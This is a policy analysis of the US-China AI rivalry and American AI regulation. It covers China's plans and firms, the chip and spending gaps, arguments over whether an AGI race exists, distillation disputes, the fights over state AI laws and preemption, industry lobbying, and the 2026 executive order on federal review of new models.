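Specialists disagree about how keen Beijing is on AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the Plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Before the Plan was final, Arcesati expected planners to bet heavily on AI and argued in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing regards it as unlike any other general-purpose technology. But the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes a focus on broad, practical use. The one large number that officials attached to AI was an economic projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by 2030. All of this fits the diffusion race much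 better than the race to AGI.

The planners' approach to safety also suggests that the Chinese government does not expect to build AGI soon. The planners want monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI, but the only risks they name are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. A government that expected to build AGI soon would have reason to worry about other risks too, though it might not discuss them in public.

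Transformer found no pooling of compute for an AGI project, but the Plan does provide for a nationwide computing network, with a platform to monitor and schedule computing power and common standards for pooling it. The network is most likely meant to give more firms access to compute, in line with the rest of the strategy. The platform would also make it easier for Beijing to concentrate its chips on one project if it later decided to do so.

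### What Chinese company leaders are aiming for

Chinese companies are more open about AGI than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. It also lists Alibaba and Meta among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence.

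Most American labs expect to reach AGI by training ever larger language models on ever more chips. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts this. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, both argue that true AGI needs a body and has to act in the physical world. A lab that shared their view would spend more on robots and less on giant data centres.

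Other Chinese founders avoid grand claims. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng rarely gives interviews, and Wang Xingxing, whose company Unitree makes humanoid robots, tells interviewers that he builds them because it makes money. Yaqiu Wang thinks such founders have learned to be modest. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, kept a very low profile for years after he criticised financial regulators in 2020. More recently, the authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, and then blocked the sale.

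If talking about humanity's future can annoy the state, we can infer little about a company's plans from its executives' silence about AGI. Statements in favour of AGI are better evidence, although Chinese companies, like American ones, can also use them to attract engineers and investors.

### Money, chips and models

The United States is far ahead in spending. Zhipu has raised a total of about $2 billion, including its share sale, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic was committed to paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Two months of those payments would exceed the total Zhipu has raised. Anthropic had also agreed to deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, and had promised Amazon's cloud business more than $100 billion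 over ten years.

Comparing a Chinese start-up with the richest American companies exaggerates the gap in spending between the two countries, because Alibaba can pay for data centres from its other businesses and the Chinese government has announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI and robotics. Even so, American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and nobody has identified a Chinese build-out of that size. Higher spending does not necessarily mean more progress, since a company can spend more than its rival because it is less efficient.

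The United States also leads in access to chips, partly because of its export controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with an earlier round of controls. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards saving compute, for example by compressing models and running them more efficiently. Chinese labs may therefore get more work out of each chip than American labs, in which case counting chips would understate what Chinese labs can do.

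Jin and colleagues also looked at how often programmers "fork" language-model projects, or make their own copies to work on. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The Chinese increase was about twelve times as large, but it amounts to only one extra copy per project every seven weeks. The difference fits the idea that controls pushed Chinese developers towards open models. But Chinese companies were releasing many more open models in those years anyway (Alibaba alone released over 100 in 2024), and that would also have attracted programmers.

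The American lead in model performance is narrow. Caixin reports that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 most capable language models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis on 10 March 2026. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*. However, a small gap in scores can hide a larger gap in ability. A model that answers 94 out of 100 questions correctly scores only three points below one that answers 97, but it makes twice as many mistakes. Outsiders also can't rank models that labs haven't released.

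Chinese models made up 41% of open-model downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to its spring 2026 report, which was more than the American share. This count leaves out the best-known American products, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models and don't let anyone download them. Jin and colleagues found almost no mention of Chinese models in American patents, although researchers at American companies did cite them in papers. The team suspects that companies use the models but prefer not to say so in legal documents.

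These measures differ because they cover different stages of AI development and use. Companies buy chips and train models on them, and people then choose which models to use. The American lead is widest in spending and has disappeared in usage, at least for models that people can download. Someone who believes that compute decides who builds AGI can reasonably conclude that America is well ahead in that race, even though America is losing the diffusion race if it is measured by the same year's downloads.

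### The argument that the race is a fiction

*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a 2025 essay by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, makes the best-known case against the race to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was also lead author on *When the Chips are Down*, restated much of it in an article for The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy.

He is arguing against a particular scenario, in which a country uses AI to speed up AI research, pulls ahead in other fields as a result, and at some point can keep its lead for good. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as saying it is plausible that AI will at some point let the leader hold its advantage indefinitely. But he objects to the claim that two countries are already competing for such a lead.

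He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that China isn't trying to win this one. Most of its influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, its top leaders haven't made AGI a national target, and there is no sign of a Chinese "Manhattan Project". (In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American programme on that model to acquire AGI.) He adds that the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West, where companies use it to resist regulation. He concludes that the story began as a fiction and largely remains one, and that it is dangerous because it encourages developers to cut corners on safety and could provoke the race it describes.

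The premise about China's aims is the best supported, because the national plans confirm it. The premise about who describes a race is weaker evidence, because Americans could be the only people describing one and still be right, and Chinese companies would have good reason to stay quiet about it. A defender of American policy can accept that a race needs two competitors and say it doesn't matter. Washington worries that a Chinese lab might build AGI first, and a lab could do that without orders from Beijing.

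*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* largely agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh and adds that neither country shows the secrecy that marked the nuclear arms race. It also notes that Washington keeps loosening its chip controls, which would be odd if it believed it was racing for permanent dominance. But China does show some secrecy, as its authorities have reportedly warned leading AI figures not to travel to the United States for fear that they might be detained or pressed for confidential information.

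### The case that the rivalry is real

The strongest evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is how close Chinese models are to American ones. If Chinese labs are a few months behind, they could overtake American labs that stopped, whatever is in the Five-Year Plan. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Chinese labs would probably follow closely if an American lab reached superintelligence, and America would be unlikely to keep a monopoly unless its advantage were immediately decisive. The small gap makes the rivalry more real, but a lead that lasts only a few months is worth less and is a poor reason to take large risks.

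The ambitions of Chinese companies are also harder to dismiss than Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke suggest when they write that the race to AGI is between American companies. The American government has no AGI project either, so if private labs are enough to make a race in America, Alibaba and DeepSeek are in it too, with less money. Ó hÉigeartaigh would presumably reply that a contest among a dozen companies isn't a contest between two nations, and so doesn't justify treating the American companies as national assets.

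The Chinese armed forces can use AI without AGI. China's Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, with AI and unmanned systems, according to the defence publication Janes. American generals would have to respond to that even if nobody ever built AGI. This is a good argument for military spending and for keeping some chips from the Chinese military. It is a much weaker argument for requests such as free training data or fewer state laws, which companies have also justified by citing the rivalry with China.

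China's intentions can also change or be hidden. Chinese planners react quickly. Trivium notes that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had been popular for only a few months when they appeared in the Plan. Yaqiu Wang writes that once Beijing calls a technology strategic, it pushes companies, banks and research institutes in the same direction. A decision to pursue AGI could therefore take effect faster in China than in America.

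A large secret project would be hard to conceal. It would need many thousands of advanced chips in a country that is short of them, and Chinese companies would notice if the state took theirs. There are no signs of this, which is fairly good evidence that no crash programme exists now, but little evidence about whether one will exist in 2028. Even *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, which describes China as mobilising state power to close the gap, finds that no government or company has a clear idea of what winning would mean.

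### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Developers distil a model by sending it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones.

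Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Their defence was self-interested, but Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta also called distillation a normal technique in July, in an open letter on open models. The disagreement is about copying at this scale and against the seller's terms.

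Copying a rival's product is usually cheaper than inventing one, so even a company that only wanted customers would do it. The accusation of copying therefore doesn't prove that Chinese companies will go to great lengths to catch up, though people who believe in the race can treat it as proof. The accusation is also a problem for the argument that America must not slow down. If Chinese labs depend on American models to improve, they would have less to copy when American labs slowed, and would slow down as well.

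It is uncertain how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. The research on saving compute that Jin and colleagues describe supports the second view, as do the wins of Moonshot's Kimi K3 over American models. A model that only imitated another would rarely beat it, although a lab can learn from several models at once and add its own training. A better test would be whether the gap widens over the next few releases if American labs manage to stop the copying, as it should if distillation is the main reason the gap is narrow.

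### How Chinese state media read the American debate

Chinese state media are a party to this dispute, so their reporting deserves as much suspicion as an American company's submission. *Global Times* belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group. Chinese companies would gain if Washington dropped its chip controls, and Beijing would gain if other countries saw American warnings about safety as a trick.

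Qi interviewed several Chinese experts for the newspaper in September 2026, after Amodei had called for a slowdown and the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had ruled out a moratorium because of China. They described the two positions as one policy of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Zhou Mi, who works at a trade research institute, said that Americans habitually think in zero-sum terms and expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. A Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

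Two days later, Global Times published a longer article, mainly about Anthropic's finances. Amodei's essay had appeared the day after the press reported that the company planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said the leading companies wanted to turn a short technical lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University said safety tests and audits cost newcomers more than established firms. The newspaper also quoted David Sacks, who had called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules it wants from its regulators. Sacks had spent years arguing that America must beat China, but he and the newspaper both opposed the proposal and had reasons to question Amodei's motives.

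The Chinese reading is partly accurate. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger", and in the same essay he asked for continued chip controls and stronger action against distillation. But he also proposed that America and other countries try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development. That proposal is hard to reconcile with the claim that he wanted only to keep China behind, unless he was sure Beijing would refuse.

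None of the experts quoted in either article thought the American worry about safety might be sincere, although people in China share it. At the political meetings in March, Qi Xiangdong, the chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that superhuman AI could escape human control. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also report strong interest in China in cooperating on such risks. Censorship may be one reason the experts agree, since, according to Yaqiu Wang, views that contradict the state's aims rarely circulate freely.

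Chinese officials object to American talk of a race, but they do track how China compares with other countries. In his work report that March, Premier Li Qiang said that Chinese models were leading the world's open-source ecosystem.

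## Case study of state AI laws and the 2025 AI Action Plan

Between 2024 and 2026, companies and politicians cited the race with China to argue against a California safety bill, for a lighter federal policy on AI, and against state AI laws in general. California's governor vetoed the bill, and the White House included much of what companies wanted in its AI Action Plan. But when the industry's allies asked Congress to suspend state AI laws, the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

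### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down, pay for a yearly outside audit and report serious safety incidents. Wiener wanted to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological weapon that caused mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. The AI Now Institute describes the bill as baseline documentation and review for a very narrow class of models.

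The website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their assembly members. Both houses of the legislature still passed the bill by large majorities in August 2024.

Other opponents made economic arguments, including eight Democratic members of Congress who wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for "the innovation economy of California". According to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, the industry used economic arguments widely against SB 1047, while national security arguments seem to work best in Washington. That makes sense, since a governor has to worry about jobs and tax revenue but doesn't run foreign policy.

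Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and did not mention China in his veto message. He objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and size, so it would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model while missing smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also worried about curtailing innovation, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. He mentioned national security only to reject the view that California had no role in regulating AI's effects on it.

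Newsom's silence about China is fairly good evidence that it did not decide the matter, because politicians of both parties accepted the argument and he would have had little reason to hide that it persuaded him. The evidence is not conclusive, since some of the people who lobbied him may have opposed the bill partly because of China but chosen an argument better suited to a governor. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He signed it even though the release of DeepSeek's R1 in the meantime had made the warning about China more plausible.

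The AI Now Institute also accuses Anthropic of wavering over SB 1047. Anthropic first opposed the bill and asked for amendments, and it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" only after legislators had made several of them.

### The AI Action Plan and what companies had asked for

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, four months after the companies sent their submissions. The table compares the companies' main requests with the plan and with what the Trump administration had said or done before it read the submissions.

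| Request | In the plan | The administration's position before the submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state AI laws (OpenAI, Google) | Changed: agencies should consider a state's AI rules when they award AI funding | Against regulation in general, with no policy on state laws |
| Fair use for training data (OpenAI, Google, Meta) | Ignored | None |
| Faster permits and more electricity (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic) | Adopted: exemptions from environmental review, and federal land for data centres | Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day |
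| Public finance for data centres (OpenAI) | Mostly ignored, though an order of the same day allowed loans and grants | None |
| More AI in government (OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir) | Adopted, without Palantir's target of 1% of agency budgets | Trump had ordered a review of the purchasing rules |
| Freedom to release open models (Meta) | Changed: encouragement, but no promise to exempt them from export controls | Vice President JD Vance had defended open models |
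| Easier exports to friendly countries (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google) | Adopted: packages of American chips, models and software for allies | Unsettled; it dropped Biden's three-tier system in May |
| Tighter chip controls on China (Anthropic, Palantir) | Partly adopted: better enforcement and limits on more chipmaking parts | It had kept Biden's controls on China |
| Federal testing of models for security risks (Anthropic) | Adopted, with voluntary cooperation from developers | Trump had revoked Biden's order, which included reporting of test results |
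| An easier way to challenge patents (Google) | Ignored | None |

Companies got most of the general direction they wanted, but fewer of the specific measures. The administration had already committed itself to much of what it adopted before OpenAI and Google sent their submissions in March 2025, so the adopted requests don't prove that lobbying worked. In January Trump ordered officials to remove policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation", and in the same order he commissioned the plan. In February Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

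If the White House had a 90% chance of adopting faster permits without any influence from the submissions, and a 95% chance with some, then finding faster permits in the plan would raise the odds of influence by only about 6%. The White House had also received more than 10,000 public comments, so almost any policy it chose would have matched someone's request.

We can learn more from requests that the administration did not already favour. OpenAI made its most dramatic claim about China in support of fair use, but the plan contains nothing on copyright. In his speech on the day the plan was released, Trump repeated the industry's argument, including the point that China doesn't pay for training data, but he left the question to the courts.

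Companies most plausibly influenced the plan's provisions on federal testing. Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI safety, yet the plan directs a federal centre to test advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to study Chinese models as well. This is close to what Anthropic had requested. If national security arguments contributed to these provisions, they helped preserve a form of oversight. But security officials may have wanted the tests anyway, and only drafts of the plan or meeting notes could separate their influence from Anthropic's.

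The public submissions also leave out what companies asked for in private. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) points out that no major technology company proposed in March that China should get leading American AI chips. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied personally, Trump let the company resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Judging Nvidia's influence by comparing the public submissions with the plan would therefore miss its biggest success of that summer.

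Some of the plan is also hard to attribute to lobbying. The White House told agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free from "ideological bias". That condition mainly creates work and risk for the companies selling the models.

### The moratorium that the Senate struck out

Companies had a better chance of preemption in Congress, because a federal statute can override state law. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's large budget bill. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the moratorium's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May, but members were voting mainly on taxes and spending, so the result is weak evidence that the warning persuaded anyone. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said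 afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. Opponents included child-safety groups, musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations, 40 state attorneys general and many Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where many of those musicians live, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on children and artists. She then withdrew her support and moved to delete the moratorium, which the Senate voted to do by 99 to 1 early on 1 July.

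The margin overstates the opposition, since Cruz voted to delete the moratorium once he knew he had lost, and others probably did the same. Still, the moratorium failed even though Republicans controlled the Senate, the White House supported it, and few senators of either party disputed that America should beat China. Its defeat suggests that attaching China to a proposal is not always enough to get it through Washington, contrary to what Samm Sacks said people there believe.

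The moratorium failed, but without the race argument it might never have reached the Senate. Senators had to weigh a distant and uncertain loss to China against the complaints of parents, musicians and governors in their own states. The argument probably works better on decisions such as chip exports or Pentagon spending, where fewer voters expect a direct loss.

### Executive orders and the FRONTIER Act

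Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left preemption out of the annual defence bill. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from the part of the federal broadband money not meant for building networks.

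The order did not repeal any state law, and a president can't do so alone. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has raised the same objection to each later step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Neither the task force nor the commission's theory had produced a court ruling by the end of November.

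Colorado weakened its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on telling people when AI is in use. EPIC said the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have hastened the change, but Polis had voiced doubts when he signed the original law, and legislators had postponed it before Trump's order.

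Other states went ahead with AI legislation despite Trump's order. About a week after the order, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for the most advanced models. Illinois passed its own bill on such models in 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting,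 but would create federal duties in those areas. It would not affect state rules for businesses that use AI, state protections for children or state laws that apply to everyone.

Obernolte promised that the bill would keep America "the global leader in AI", and the sponsors stressed in their summary the need to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This language is milder than the warning that accompanied the moratorium, perhaps because Obernolte needed Democratic votes and was offering regulation in return for preemption.

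House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. Trump can still veto whatever the new Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to favour a light-touch law. At the end of 2026 there is no federal preemption statute, and the state laws still apply.

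### The money on each side

According to Responsible Statecraft, Meta had given the American Edge Project more than $85 million by 2024. The group paid for advertisements that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The political fund Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Sources differ on how much Leading the Future has raised. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) calls it a $140 million network. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In late November 2026, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks federal filings, put the network's declared receipts at $80.8 million and its spending at $37.3 million across 50 races. The declared total seems to count a $5 million transfer between two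 of the committees twice. Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave $50 million, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million. The $140 million figure may include pledges, or money for an affiliate called Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Announced and declared totals also differed earlier, when the network announced $125 million for 2025 while its main committee declared $50.3 million, as NOTUS reported.

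Meta has concentrated on the states. Jenkins reports that its super PACs were prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates in this election cycle, and that it and Google created a $10 million fund for California's legislative races. Meta would have less reason to spend this much on state legislators if it expected Washington to override state laws soon, so the spending may have been a precaution in case preemption failed.

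The largest opposing group, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic has given it $40 million, Jenkins reports, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the network. Spending had reached $23.3 million in 14 races by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Critics have suggested that Anthropic, too, favours policies that would benefit its business. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, has support from current and former OpenAI employees and from a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, so there is disagreement within the companies too.

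The two sides fought most directly over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and three other AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million to support him. He came a close second despite the larger spending on his side, so the result is little evidence that spending wins elections. Bores argued that the fight had made AI a more prominent issue. Fortune (2026) examined 35 elections up to June and concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

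These sums also don't measure how well the argument about China works. The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs, and most of them don't discuss AI. The money mostly goes to supporting friendly candidates with whatever message suits the district. The argument about China is aimed more at people already in office. Marc Andreessen has said policymakers who favour regulation change their tone when he brings up China. This is a lobbyist's account of his own success, though it is consistent with Senate hearings, where both parties talk about beating China.

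### The argument that deregulation weakens security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, tests the security argument by asking whether removing safety rules would make a country safer if the race were real.

Legislators normally weigh a rule's burdens against the harm it prevents. Abiri argues that the language of national security replaces this comparison with the belief that every month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". If a rule creates a 1% chance of losing the race, and losing means the end of American freedom, then almost no benefit can justify the rule. Opponents of deregulation also start to look unpatriotic. Each country can use the other's haste to justify its own, hence the "mutual" in Abiri's title.

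The same reasoning can also support the opposite policy. If AI has a 1% chance of escaping human control and killing everyone, almost no gain in speed can justify skipping a safety test. Survival arguments therefore can't settle the question without estimates of the probabilities on both sides and how much a particular rule would change them.

Abiri argues that deregulation makes sense for security only if three assumptions hold. The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. He points out that the measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, which is a good reason to doubt that a few months' head start would last. A defender of deregulation could reply that, with so small a gap, even a short delay might put China ahead. But Abiri's evidence implies that China couldn't keep such a lead for long either, unless reaching some level of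 AI first gave a country a decisive advantage, as believers in a race to AGI expect.

The second assumption is that safety rules slow innovation substantially. Abiri argues that good rules often speed it up by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with helping to create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. He acknowledges, though, that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a car emissions standard is quite different from an audit of a language model. Researchers could measure the effect directly by comparing how long similar models took to reach the market with and without a given rule.

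The third assumption is that moving faster brings more security than the rules would have. Abiri thinks it brings less. In the near term, he expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later, without checks on models and on orders for synthetic DNA, AI could help small groups make biological weapons that once only a few state laboratories could produce. In the long term, competing developers might release AGI that nobody can control. His case is most convincing on DNA, because an American rule would help protect Americans from such weapons whoever was winning the race. It is weaker where foreign models could do the same damage, since American rules wouldn't bind their developers.

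The White House did not fully adopt the Regulation Sacrifice. In the Action Plan, it called for federal tests of advanced models and required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The Senate's vote also suggests that the belief has less influence in Congress than Abiri fears, and he notes that the moratorium never became law.

### What a patchwork of state laws costs

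Companies would have reasons to dislike 50 sets of AI rules even if China had no AI industry. Developers usually release one model nationwide. When states define "high-risk" uses differently or require different assessments, a developer has to meet the strictest rule on every point, make separate versions or stay out of some states. Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future told Jenkins that it is very hard to combine protection with innovation "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion".

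Legal costs are also a bigger burden for small firms, because a company with 20 employees needs much the same advice about a new law as one with 20,000. A strict California law can also in effect bind a developer in Texas, where voters had no say in it.

The size of these costs depends on how the laws differ. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California's SB 53 normally gives them 15 days. A company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, which costs little more than complying with New York's law alone. Both laws focus on the largest developers, so start-ups have more reason to worry about laws like Colorado's original act, which covered ordinary business uses such as hiring and lending. OpenAI's count of 781 state bills in 2025 is a poor measure of the burden because most bills never become law.

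The states' strongest reply is that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws. Public First Action says it opposes freezing state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", so it could accept a federal standard it considers strong enough. The cost of a patchwork of state laws is a reason for a single national rule, but that rule could be strict or lax. Companies that cite the patchwork while asking for a moratorium with no federal standard need a second argument for having fewer rules, and they often use the race with China.

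Trahan's floor preemption would set a national minimum but let states go further, so companies would still face different rules in different states. A ceiling, which no state could exceed, would remove those differences in the areas it covered. But it would also stop states from acting if Congress set the standard too low or failed to update it.

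## Case study of federal review of new models in 2026

On 21 May 2026 Trump refused to sign an executive order on government testing of new AI models, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. Twelve days later he signed a nearly identical order. Both texts are public, so we can compare what opponents of the first version objected to with what the White House changed. This comparison is closer to process tracing than matching companies' requests with a finished plan.

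The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic announced it in April but did not release it to the public because it feared hackers would use it against banks, hospitals and other critical services. It gave access to the government and a small group of technology and financial companies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when Anthropic wanted to add more companies, the White House stopped it on national security grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but the government examined OpenAI's plans for wider access less closely. Officials were already deciding case by case who could use the most powerful models, without any written procedure.

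IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes three camps in the administration that disagreed about what the procedure should be. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but still had influence with him, wanted as few rules as possible. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a middle position and wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions, because foreign adversaries could turn models like Mythos into weapons. According to a White House official quoted by TechCentral.ie, Hegseth's camp wanted to do everything possible to stop such a model "ending up in China". Fear of China was therefore already being used in the White House to argue for controls when Sacks later used it to oppose them.

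### What the May draft contained

Most of the leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, concerned the government's own computers. Agencies would have to strengthen their defences, and government and industry would coordinate through a new Treasury-led clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

The disputed part dealt with new models. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test to decide which models were capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to these models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. Participation was voluntary, and the drafters added that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing.

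In the draft, the 90 days come before release to the trusted partners, although most press reports described them as coming before public release. A developer that used all 90 days might therefore have waited considerably longer before selling the model to everyone.

That would have helped China more in the diffusion race than in the race to AGI. Amodei later said that American companies usually lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months at most, and ninety days is a quarter to a half of that. But a lab can keep using and improving a model internally while the government tests it, so the review would have done little to slow American companies in the race to AGI. It would have hurt them more in the diffusion race, because customers who can't yet buy an American model may choose another one, though the delay would also have kept Chinese developers from distilling the model until its release.

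In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) accept that a 90-day review puts a lab at a real disadvantage if its competitors don't take part. They also doubt that the government has enough staff for the reviews, citing a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. If all six had been covered models, a 90-day review would have meant about six models under test at any time, and a 30-day review about two. Frazier and Rozenshtein still think the draft is worth these drawbacks, and consider it about as modest as a federal measure on frontier AI could be.

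### The call that stopped the signing

Officials briefed the companies on Tuesday 19 May. Michael Kratsios and others also briefed Sacks that week, and he told them he could live with the order but wanted a shorter review, according to *Silicon override* (2026), which carries *The Washington Post*'s reporting. On Wednesday the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. Sacks began to raise concerns that night, and on Thursday morning he phoned Trump without telling the White House staff. An official quoted in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) said Sacks "derailed it". The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

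According to these two accounts, Sacks told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, and that federal reviews would slow innovation and make America lose the AI race to China. He also warned that a voluntary system could become mandatory, that companies would have to hold back minor updates, and that a future administration could abuse the system. Officials who had worked on the draft answered that the order wouldn't cover minor updates or bind a future president. Some officials argued that without a review, China could use the new models to attack the United States.

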